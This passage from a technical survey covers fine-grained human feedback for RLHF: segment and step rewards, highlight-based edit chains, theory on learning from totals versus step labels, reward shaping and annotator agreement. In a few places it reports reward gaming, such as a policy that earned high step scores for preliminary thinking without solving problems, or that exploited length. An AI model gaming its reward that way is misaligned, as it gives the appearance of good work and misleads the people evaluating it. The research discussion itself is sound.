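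Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, infer segment rewards from comparisons of whole answers. They average the rewards within each answer when fitting the reward model, because the preferred answers in their data seemed better on average rather than in total, but they sum the rewards in PPO. Adding a constant to every segment's reward doesn't change the difference between two answers' averages, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. In a sum, however, the constant rewards or punishes length. Before training the policy, they subtract the typical reward for a segment's position in the answer, which should remove most of this effect. They note that other data may need a rule other than averaging.

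With the minimum, an answer's reward is the score of its worst segment. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use it for written steps of mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin a solution. They object that the sum grows with the number of steps, and when they used it in experiments, the policy learned to get high scores for preliminary thinking without solving the problem. With the minimum, adding true sentences around the error in the gas answer doesn't raise the reward. An answer with only the first sentence still gets full marks, as it does with the average.

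*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) also tries combining step scores by taking their product or their maximum. The maximum makes some sense if one decisive step is enough to reach the right result. In a factual answer, however, one true sentence would earn the whole answer a high reward even if all the others were false.

To reduce toxic language, Wu and colleagues used Perspective, an existing tool that scores the toxicity of any text from 0 to 1. Each sentence's reward was the score of the text before it minus the score once the sentence was added. If the score starts at 0 and is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. They add up to −0.5, the negative of the final score. The intermediate scores cancel for any number of sentences, so splitting the score this way does not change which complete answer is best.

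### Segment boundaries and category weights

The size of a segment is a compromise between precision and reliable labels. Two workers often marked different boundaries for the same error, but they agreed 83 percent of the time on whether a clause contained a relevance error and 92 percent on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore used clauses and sentences as their segments. They also threw out relevance marks shorter than five words, most of which carried little information or came from very strict workers.

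Rewarding individual tokens creates a different difficulty. Yin and colleagues point out that a token such as "Brit" or "cod" may be only part of a word, and its contribution depends on what follows. They start a new segment wherever the initial model is unsure about the next token, assuming that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning.

Splitting at punctuation makes the reward depend partly on how an answer is punctuated. The first two sentences of the gas answer each contain a comma (in the second, it comes before "at about 21 percent"), so Wu and colleagues' rule would count each as two clauses, and the two extra clauses would add 0.6 to the total. Putting the same figures in parentheses without a comma would remove the extra reward. Scoring relevance by clause also makes it count for more than its weight suggests, because a sentence with two clauses can gain or lose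 0.6 for relevance but only 0.5 for factual accuracy.

The highlights don't determine the weights, so developers have to choose them. Wu and colleagues fixed the factual weight at 0.5, searched over the others and chose values at which all three rewards rose during training. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average output by about a third. In a whole-output comparison, by contrast, annotators decide how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false statement.

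Every error within a category receives the same penalty. Naming the wrong gas would be penalized as much as giving oxygen's share as 22 percent. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes an alternative in which people rate each segment on a scale and the reward model learns to predict the rating, so that a serious error can receive a larger penalty than a minor one. Annotators would then have to judge how serious each error is as well as locate it.

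### Turning highlights into edits

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turn highlights into comparisons in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators read long answers based on a source document, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They marked about 4.7 passages per answer as disliked and 0.5 as liked.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had written the answer, then revised it. The researchers gave it the answer, the source document and all of one annotator's highlights and reasons, and told it to revise one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, writing out the whole answer after each change. It could adjust nearby words to keep the text coherent. The researchers measured the distance between successive versions to detect steps that changed several places at once, and they discarded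 and regenerated any sequence with such a step. This produced 277 "improvement chains" with 1,303 steps in total. In each step, the later version counts as preferred to the one before it.

For the gas answer, suppose an annotator dislikes the third sentence because it is false and the fourth because it repeats what the percentages already imply. The first rewrite replaces "Carbon dioxide" with "Argon", and the second replaces the fourth sentence with something more useful. The original and the two rewrites form a chain of three versions, which gives two training pairs.

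The first pair differs only in the name of the gas. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two versions, so those of the tokens before "Carbon" cancel. Those of the later tokens don't cancel exactly, because the same words follow a different context in each version, but most of the training signal should still fall on the correction. In the earlier comparison with the oxygen-first answer, DPO raised the probability of every token in the preferred answer, including the false sentence. Training on this pair lowers the probability of the wrong name and, unlike a negative token weight, also gives the policy the correct one.

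The edits also give the policy less incentive to write longer outputs, because the researchers asked the model to keep each edit about as long as the text it replaced unless the feedback called for a different length.

However, very similar pairs are harder to train on. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two versions, so training can widen the gap while making both less probable. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO could fail catastrophically on these pairs, and that a related method, anchored preference optimization, worked better in their validation tests.

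The more basic weakness is that nobody checks whether a rewrite is an improvement. If a small model is told that the third sentence is false, it might replace carbon dioxide with neon, and the pair would then teach the policy to prefer one error to another. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, for instance because its style has become inconsistent. They also have no estimate of how much each step improves the answer.

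*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses edits that users make themselves. It treats the edited text as preferred to the original and assumes that these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It is easier to justify treating the new version as preferred when the person who disliked the passage also wrote the replacement, but writing a replacement takes more effort than highlighting.

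### Passages that nobody marked

Suppose an annotator marks the fourth sentence of the gas answer as repetitive but misses the false sentence about carbon dioxide. Kreutzer and colleagues weight unmarked words as correct, so every token of the false sentence gets a weight of 0.5 and becomes more probable. Wu and colleagues' factual classifier is trained on it as an example of a sentence without an error.

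An improvement chain leaves the false sentence unchanged. Both versions in the pair contain it, with the same preceding text if the edit comes later, so it has little or no direct effect on the loss. This suits CH-Wang and colleagues' data, because they did not tell annotators how many passages to mark and they note that people may leave out complaints they would agree with if asked.

Petrushkov and colleagues use highlights to mark correct text, so an unmarked word has no weight and a missed highlight only wastes data. They had no human highlights, so they simulated them by marking the longest stretch that a translation shared with a reference translation, then tested the effect of user mistakes. Without mistakes, the English-to-Spanish model scored 38.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference. The score was 38.9 when a quarter of the marked words were dropped, but 37.2 when a quarter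 were wrong. When half were wrong, the model did no better than it did without feedback.

The instructions to annotators can also create gaps in the labels. Wu and colleagues told workers not to check a passage for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant, so a passage without a factual mark could be either true or unchecked. They excluded sentences marked as irrelevant but not as factually wrong from the factual classifier's training, because it would otherwise have learned that some false statements were true.

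### Missing content

Annotators can't highlight a word that the output leaves out. Kreutzer and colleagues give the example of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", which the system translated into German without "ordinarily". The remaining German words are acceptable, so there is nothing obvious to mark. Their annotators asked for a way to indicate missing parts and words in the wrong order. When they could choose between marking and correcting a sentence, they most often said they chose correcting because the sentence needed an insertion or a new word order.

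If the gas answer ended after oxygen, every sentence would be true and relevant, and neither classifier would find an error. The summed reward gives the policy some incentive to continue, since a true sentence about argon adds 0.8, but any other true and relevant sentence adds just as much because the reward doesn't account for the user's request for three gases.

Annotators can flag missing material by attaching the complaint to text that is there. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of reasons includes "generic or incomplete" and "lacks depth or useful detail". An annotator can highlight a thin passage and tick one of these, and the rewriting model can then add what is missing. This works best when the missing material has an obvious place near something the answer already covers. Annotators could also tick reasons that applied to the answer as a whole.

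When an answer was incomplete, as three quarters were, Wu and colleagues had workers mark the sentences in the source Wikipedia passages that contained the missing information, and then write a corrected answer. The researchers did not turn these judgements into +1 and −1 labels, citing earlier work in which comparisons were more reliable than error labels for judging a complete text.

They built the comparisons automatically, without asking workers to compare answers. First they matched each clause of the corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, which gave a list of the source sentences a complete answer would use. They did the same for four answers sampled from the starting model, then paired these answers and marked the one with less missing information as preferred. They trained a reward model on the resulting 6,821 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

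The choice of zero point doesn't give the policy an incentive to write more segments, because each answer gets only one completeness score. The policy can still raise that score by including more of the source, so the relevance reward has to limit how much the policy copies. The completeness score is given at the last token, so it doesn't indicate where the sentence about argon should have gone.

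## What theory says about the value of finer feedback

A score for a whole answer contains some information about its parts, because different answers share sentences. Suppose each true sentence about the atmosphere is worth 1 and each false one −1, and annotators report only the total. An answer with the nitrogen sentence, the oxygen sentence and the false sentence about carbon dioxide scores 1. The score is 3 if a true sentence about argon replaces the false one, and 2 if there is no third sentence. Subtracting 2 from each of the other two scores gives −1 for the carbon dioxide sentence and 1 for the argon sentence, although nobody marked either of them.

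The nitrogen and oxygen sentences always appear together in these answers, so the totals show only that their values add up to 2. Values of 5 and −3 fit the totals as well as 1 and 1. This ambiguity does no harm if the trained policy also writes both sentences, but a policy trained on 5 and −3 would learn to leave out the oxygen sentence. Whether totals can replace judgements of separate steps therefore depends on how well the collected answers cover what the policy might write.

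### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their data are $n$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps and a label for its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. $H$ is called the horizon. For a language model, a trajectory is a complete answer, the state at each step is the text so far, and the action is the next token or sentence.

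The method looks through a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step rewards and picks the one, $\hat r$, whose sums come closest to the labels (by least squares). With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average according to the fitted rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The theorem doesn't promise that each step reward is right. It promises that errors in them nearly cancel when one adds up what a policy earns, which is enough for choosing between policies.

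$C$ measures coverage. For each pair of state and action, the ratio is how often the new policy reaches that pair divided by how often the policy that produced the data did, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy writes the argon sentence after the oxygen sentence in 30 percent of its answers and the old one did so in 3 percent, the ratio for that pair is 10.

The ratio of how often the two policies produce a complete trajectory can be much larger than the ratio for a single step. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If the state records only which choice comes next, the ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the complete trajectory.

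The proof is difficult because errors might cancel in the old data but not in the new policy's trajectories. Suppose many trajectories pass through the same state, with openings A and B before it and endings X and Y after it. What follows depends only on the state (the Markov property), so the data contain all four combinations. If the errors add up to about zero in both A–X and B–X, then A and B must have about the same error. By the same reasoning, so must X and Y. Every combination then has a small total error, whichever ones the new policy produces most often. The argument fails for states the old policy rarely visited, but a small $C$ means the new policy rarely visits them either.

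A developer could therefore fit step rewards on half the data, fill in the missing rewards on the other half, and run any algorithm designed for step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels do better in practice, it is probably because the algorithms are weak, not because the totals contain too little information.

### When the state is the whole text so far

That conclusion is harder to apply to language models. The proof requires that different openings can lead to the same state, which is impossible if the state is the full text so far. The last state then contains nearly the whole answer, so the ratio for a single step becomes as large as the ratio for a complete trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO, and point to robotics as a field where the theorem is more useful.

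If training raises the probability of every token in an answer by 10 percent, the probability of the whole answer grows by a factor of about 45 for 40 tokens and about $4\times10^{16}$ for 400. The KL penalty limits this growth. Under the formula for the best penalized policy, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. With $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 for an answer of any length. But if the reward is a sum over sentences, $\Delta$ grows with the answer's length, and the limit grows exponentially.

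One could define the state more coarsely, for example as the list of facts the answer has given so far. Different openings could then lead to the same state, but the assumption that rewards add up over steps would be harder to satisfy. The value of a sentence could depend only on that list, and not on whether the sentence contradicts the wording of an earlier one or repeats a joke. With the full text as the state, where the theorem helps least, additivity is no restriction because one can always put the entire reward on the last token.

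The set of candidates must also contain the true step reward, and the labels must be right on average, meaning that annotators' totals must reflect every error. If annotators miss the error in the carbon dioxide sentence when they judge the whole answer but would catch it when asked to mark errors, the highlights contain information that no analysis of the totals can recover.

Poor coverage also causes problems when the feedback is comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which picking the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the fit uses. An answer that annotators rarely compared can get too high a score by chance, and the policy then picks it. Choosing by the low end of each score's plausible range instead makes the loss shrink as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues see this as a rationale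 for penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point.

### The cost of length and of using comparisons

Even with good coverage, the factor $H^{3/2}$ means that keeping the error bound constant requires data in proportion to $H^3$, so doubling the length requires eight times as many answers. This is an upper limit, and the method may need less. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, establish the worst case up to logarithmic factors by proving matching upper and lower bounds. Their lower bound holds even when each step has only two options and the coverage ratio is at most 2.

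In their setting, each step is worth up to 1, so the total can reach $H$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best total takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. If the tolerated shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, the number of trajectories grows with $H^2$, so answers ten times as long need a hundred times as many labels. According to Ren and Xie, using totals instead of step rewards increases the number needed by a factor of $H$. However, an annotator who labels every step must make $H$ judgements per answer, so much of the saving may disappear if the annotator's time is the main expense.

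Both papers extend their results to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In Jia and colleagues' version, the error bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total. The factor is about 7 for $V=1$ and 110,000 for $V=5$. It grows because people choose the better answer about 99.3 percent of the time when the totals differ by 5 and 99.8 percent when they differ by 6, so telling these differences apart takes a great many comparisons. Annotators who counted errors would not have this problem.

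Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study training in which the policy keeps producing new trajectories. Their method collects a comparison only when the reward functions that still fit the data differ on a trajectory, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the number of trajectories. They also show that the method requires knowing how score gaps translate into choice probabilities. Suppose annotators always prefer a correct answer to a partly correct one, and a partly correct answer to a wrong one. Their choices are not enough to determine whether a policy that is always partly correct is better than one that is correct half the time and wrong half the time. Comparing single sentences instead of whole answers would not remove this weakness of relative judgements.

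### When totals are far less informative

The results so far assume that the total is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct. They prove that any method may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with good coverage. An example is a lock with 20 switches that opens for only one setting. Random attempts put each switch in the right position half the time, so the coverage ratio is 2, but only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and all the failures look the same. If someone marks which switches are right, a single attempt is enough to find the correct setting.

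A language model rarely starts out this badly. If 95 percent of its sentences are correct, a 20-sentence answer is free of errors about 36 percent of the time, so successes and failures are both common enough to learn from. Comparisons also avoid part of the problem, because an annotator can prefer the answer with fewer errors even when both contain some. The lock example better fits a hard proof that the policy almost never completes.

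Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that learning from total rewards can be hard even when trajectories are short. They construct a two-step problem in which totals require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of features in the reward function, while step rewards require only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. They also find that totals are sufficient for a learner that gathers its own data, with a number of samples polynomial in the horizon, if a small set of distributions over states and actions can cover everything its policies might do. Coverage in the two-step problem is presumably very poor, since otherwise this guarantee would apply.

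Chen and colleagues also find that fitting a reward model first and then optimizing the policy against it can fail no matter how much data is collected, because a wrong reward model may lead the learner to trajectories that never expose the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and value predictions together. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model first, although developers can collect new human judgements on the policy's latest answers.

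Two works from 2026 claim larger advantages for step labels in chains of reasoning. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a preprint, considers processes that end in a single pass or fail. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical signal that distinguishes a good earlier step from a bad one. The number of final outcomes needed to detect a bad step $t$ therefore grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^{H-t}$, where $H$ is the total number of steps. In one example, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta=0.9$, but only 32 if $\eta=0.7$.

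Drawing more continuations from the same point helps only to a limited extent because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than ten independent ones. Intermediate checks work better because the signal's decay starts over at each one. If the signal decays at the same rate at every step, spacing the checks evenly best protects the step that is hardest to evaluate. This suggests that feedback on segments could provide much of the benefit of feedback on every step.

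Emadi's result does not contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the coverage ratio in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the horizon. Whether the result applies to highlights depends on whether the signal really fades. In the gas answer, an annotator who judges the whole text can still read the false sentence, however many sentences follow it. Emadi's model better fits a calculation in which someone checks only the final number. Even there, if only the result matters, an early mistake that barely changes the chance of a correct result lowers the policy's performance only slightly, although many such losses can add up. Step labels matter more if the reasoning itself has to be sound.

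In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that a model needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples to learn to check $n$-step chains of reasoning from final answers alone as from step labels. For 20 steps, that is 6.7 times as many. The claim assumes that models can reach the same answers equally often by different reasoning.

There is some doubt about the size of this gap, because the claimed ratio of 6.7 does not follow from the proof sketch. The sketch bounds the error after $T$ examples at no more than $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and no less than $d\,n\ln T/T$ with final answers, where $d$ measures how complex the checking task is. For $n = 20$ steps and $T = 10{,}000$ examples, these bounds differ by a factor of about 1.5.

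### How much a ranking is worth

Annotators can also give finer feedback by ranking several answers instead of choosing between two. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies how many rounds it takes to put a fixed collection of items in order when the learner picks which $k$ items to show in each round. It assumes that choices follow the Plackett–Luce model. If the annotator names only the best item, showing larger sets instead of pairs essentially does not reduce the number of rounds. If the annotator ranks the top $m$ items in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about $m$.

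Choosing the best of nine answers is hardly more useful than choosing the better of two, because two effects roughly offset each other. Larger sets cover more answers at once, but a round shows which of two given answers is better only if one of them wins. If the nine answers are about equally good, that happens in only two rounds out of nine.

When the answers are equally good, the Plackett–Luce model allows a more exact calculation. The table shows how many separate comparisons of random pairs give as much information about the scores as one judgement of each kind. The figures for full rankings use the large-sample variances that Zhu and colleagues derive for the two ways of fitting a model to them.

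| Judgement | Four answers | Nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer only | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, fitted whole | 3.8 | 12.3 |

A ranking of nine answers implies 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons, so it saves effort if it takes an annotator less than 12 times as long as a single comparison. Fitting the ranking as a whole extracts about 14 percent more information than splitting it into pairs when there are nine answers, and about 6 percent more when there are four. A modest flaw in the Plackett–Luce model could outweigh these gains. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for finite samples are worse for the whole-ranking fit, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

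The value of a ranking also depends on the assumptions of the Plackett–Luce model. It assumes that an annotator ranking nine answers chooses seventh place from the last three as carefully as if those three were the only ones. Real annotators may order the bottom half almost at random, and the fit would then treat that noise as information. Zhu and colleagues cite research that recommends asking people to rank no more than seven options.

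### Local rewards that change only the timing

Finer rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a condition under which they don't. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any function of the state. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, a developer may add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward without changing which policies are best. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and usually equals 1 in RLHF. If the task ends after a limited number of steps, the potential must be zero once it is over. The theorem also has a converse: for any addition that does not have this form, there are problems in which it changes the best policy.

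Wu and colleagues' toxicity rewards are an example. The whole-output reward is minus the toxicity of the complete text, and the potential is minus the toxicity of the text so far. If the toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four sentences, adding the potential terms gives these rewards:

| Sentence | Toxicity so far | Whole-output reward | Reward with potential | Sum from this sentence on, with potential |
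|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both sets of rewards add up to −0.5. If the score included a prompt that already had a toxicity of 0.3, the local rewards would add up to −0.2. The difference of 0.3 would be the same for every answer to that prompt, so the best policy would not change.

The timing of rewards still affects learning. With the whole-output reward, every sentence leads to a reward of −0.5, including the fourth, which made the text less toxic. With the potential, the fourth sentence leads to a reward of 0.1. An algorithm that credits each token with the rewards that follow it can use this difference, but basic GRPO uses only the answer's total. PPO would gain nothing if its value model were perfect, because the potential shifts the rewards and the value predictions by amounts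 that cancel in the advantage. In practice the value model is imperfect, and the local rewards supply part of what it would otherwise have to learn.

With discounting, the plain differences in toxicity no longer match the whole-output reward. If $\gamma=0.9$, the four local rewards are worth about −0.43 at the start of the answer, while the whole-output reward is worth −0.36. Two answers with the same final toxicity could get different totals depending on when the toxicity rose. Using $\gamma$ in the potential terms, as the formula requires, restores the match.

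Penalizing the level of toxicity after each sentence, instead of the change, also alters the objective. The answer in the table would get −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.3. An answer that stays at zero toxicity until its last sentence raises the score to 0.5 would get −0.5. The complete texts are equally toxic, but the policy would learn to put offensive material at the end.

Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for step rewards based on predictions of the final outcome. The best policy stays the same if each step's reward is its advantage under some fixed policy, meaning how much the step improves the expected total. The best policy can change if the reward is the expected total itself (the Q-function), and in their example the resulting policy falls short by at least a third of the maximum reward. Adding up Q-values counts the same expected reward again at every step, much as adding up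 toxicity levels counts the same offensive sentence several times.

Independent scores for each segment carry no such guarantee. The sum of the scores from a classifier trained on highlights is a new objective, under which enough true sentences can outweigh a false one. That objective may be better or worse than the score from a reward model trained on comparisons. If a policy trained on segment scores differs from one trained on whole-output scores, the cause could be the new objective, the more precise timing, or both, an ambiguity that the toxicity rewards don't have.

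Highlights could also serve as a potential. Suppose a reward model gives the flawed gas answer 0.3, where a correct one would get 0.8, and a classifier predicts that the third sentence is false. If the potential is 0 before a predicted error and −0.5 after it, the four sentences earn 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.8, which still add up to 0.3. The fourth sentence earns what it would in a correct answer, so the earlier error no longer counts against it. If the classifier flags a true sentence by mistake, some credit is misplaced during training, but the best policy is still the one that is best under the whole-output reward.

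## Studies of annotators: time, agreement and what each format can express

The theoretical results measure feedback by the number of labels and assume that the labels are right on average. In practice, developers pay for annotators' time, and annotators often disagree about the same answer. The value of highlights relative to comparisons therefore depends on how long annotators take to give each kind of feedback and how consistently they give it.

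### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose two annotators each check 100 sentences and mark 10 as false. They have five marks in common, and each also marks five sentences that the other leaves alone. They agree on 90 sentences, but two people who each marked 10 at random would already agree on about 82. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

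Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the annotators had called half the sentences false and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. With more than two annotators, $P_o$ is the average over all pairs.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and can treat a large gap between two ratings as worse than a small one:

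$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Suppose two annotators rate three answers, giving the first 2 and 3, the second 4 and 4, and the third 5 and 4. Then $D_o=(1+0+1)/3\approx0.67$. The six ratings form 15 pairs, whose average squared difference is $D_e\approx2.13$, so alpha is about 0.69.

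Both coefficients depend on the material as well as the annotators. If all the answers are about equally good, $D_e$ is small, and alpha can be low even when the ratings are never more than a point apart. Coefficients from studies that used different texts are therefore hard to compare.

### Ratings against pairwise choices

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected ratings and pairwise choices for the same 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks. They chose pairs similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Some items came up twice, which showed how consistent each person was. The table gives alpha,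 a measure of agreement between annotators.

| Data included | 5-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everything, with ratings standardized for each person | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent annotators | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Only the items with less disagreement | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardizing a rating means subtracting that person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of their ratings. This removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, and there is no equivalent correction for pairwise choices. The ratings in the last two rows are standardized in the same way.

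In a later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cite 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence against the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge reliably. They point out that raters have a fixed scale to refer to, while a choice between two similar translations can be almost arbitrary.

That conclusion depends heavily on the filtering. The researchers used a different cut-off for each format, which kept eight of the 16 raters but only five of the 14 people who made comparisons. Without filtering, the formats were equally reliable. People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing (an average alpha of 0.51, against 0.40 for ratings), but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating, on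 a scale where 10 meant very easy.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scores and pairwise choices lead to the same verdicts. They had people score Alpaca's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. They then turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of 500 pairs.

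Most conflicts between the two formats involve ties. In 45 percent of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14 percent the formats produced opposite winners. On the seven-point scale, people gave both answers the same score in 41 percent of the pairs.

Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the ratings and choices agree 63.1 percent of the time, so changing the format altered the verdicts about as much as changing the annotator did.

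The evaluation format affected the result when people judged two improved versions of Alpaca. One version used a reward model trained on ratings and the other a reward model trained on pairwise choices. GPT-3.5 provided the training feedback for both. In direct comparisons with a reference model's answers, people preferred the version trained on choices 45.1 percent of the time and the version trained on ratings 39.2 percent. When people rated the answers instead, the two versions scored almost the same. An evaluation that uses only comparisons could therefore favour a method trained on comparisons.

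### How long marking takes

Kreutzer and colleagues found that correcting a sentence translated into German took annotators about five times as long as marking its errors. Each of the ten annotators marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose either method for each of a further 100. When they had the choice, they marked 62 percent of the sentences, although six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

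That study did not include comparisons of whole translations. Wu and colleagues collected both highlights and comparisons from the same group of workers, and each took about six minutes per question. In that time a worker either marked the errors in one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers, so comparisons gave feedback on four times as many answers. But workers doing the marking task also had to find missing information in the source passages and rewrite the answer, so highlighting alone would presumably have taken less than six minutes.

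CH-Wang and colleagues report a much smaller increase in annotation time for highlights that accompany a comparison. Their annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers, and 455 seconds, or 9 percent longer, when they also highlighted passages and ticked reasons.

The extra 36 seconds seem too short for the work involved. Annotators made about ten highlights per pair of answers and ticked nearly four reasons for each highlight, which leaves about 3.5 seconds per highlight, ticks included. CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation is that comparing answers already requires careful reading and some reasoning about what is good or bad, so recording the reasons adds little time. If that is right, the 9 percent figure applies only when people have to read and compare two long answers anyway. The researchers leave open whether annotators could highlight a single answer on its own,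 and how long that would take.

CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per training pair, because each disliked passage leads to a rewrite and so another pair. However, a language model writes those extra pairs, and the researchers warn against simply counting them.

The length and difficulty of the text seem to affect annotation time at least as much as the format does. Wu and colleagues' workers spent about a minute on each comparison, judging answers to factual questions for which a human-written reply averages 65 words. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators spent seven minutes on each comparison, judging long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document.

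### When annotators highlight different passages

Agreement on highlights can be very high or very low depending on what counts as a match. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, four annotators judged the same 100 items and had a kappa of 0.47 on comparisons. If they chose the first and second answers equally often, this corresponds to agreement on about 74 percent of pairs, close to the 73 percent among InstructGPT's labelers. The four annotators' agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible.

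In Wu and colleagues' data, workers often marked different exact boundaries too. If one worker marks "Carbon dioxide" in the gas answer and another marks the whole sentence, the marks do not match, though both have found the same error. Agreement by sentence or clause was 92 percent for factual errors and 83 percent for relevance. Agreement on whether an answer was complete was 85 percent.

These percentages don't allow for chance, but they can be roughly corrected using the researchers' label counts. Kappa is about 0.66 for relevance and 0.6 for completeness. For factual errors it is at most about 0.8, because the counts leave out some sentences that workers had marked as irrelevant. Workers in this study therefore agreed fairly well on whether a particular sentence or clause contained an error, though they did not agree well on the error's boundaries.

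Kreutzer and colleagues report an alpha of 0.20 for marking translations and 0.54 for correcting them, but they first reduced each annotation to the share of words that a person had marked or changed. Two people who each marked one word, at opposite ends of a sentence, would therefore count as agreeing perfectly. The low alpha for marking means that people disagreed about how much of a sentence was wrong, but it does not measure whether they found the same errors.

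The higher agreement on corrections does not show that people who corrected were more accurate, since annotators who share a habit of rewriting too much can also agree quite well. Those who corrected changed more than twice as many words as people marked, and they left only three sentences unchanged, while those who marked left 26 percent of sentences unmarked. Some of the corrections were to translations that were already adequate and fluent.

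CH-Wang and colleagues argue that their annotators left out complaints they would have endorsed if asked, rather than really contradicting each other. Such omissions could produce very low agreement. If two people dislike the same 12 passages in an answer and each marks five of them at random, they will have only about two marks in common on average. The highlights also averaged about 80 words, so their boundaries could easily differ.

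Careless marking would also produce low overlap. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by showing annotators each other's highlights and asking whether they agree, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not do this.

Evidence from the other two studies is mixed. Wu and colleagues told their workers to identify any error and got much better agreement, which suggests that incomplete marking is part of the explanation. But they also selected 15 workers through a qualification test, gave them a human-written answer for reference, and asked mostly about facts and relevance rather than taste. In the translation study, alpha was only 0.52 when the same person marked the same sentences again. Differences of opinion between people can't explain that inconsistency, so annotators must have overlooked errors on one occasion or changed how strict they were.

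If annotators mark real problems but miss many others, developers can safely pool the highlights of several annotators, though unmarked text may still contain problems. If the marks are often wrong, pooling them collects more mistakes, and developers would do better to keep only the passages that at least two annotators marked.

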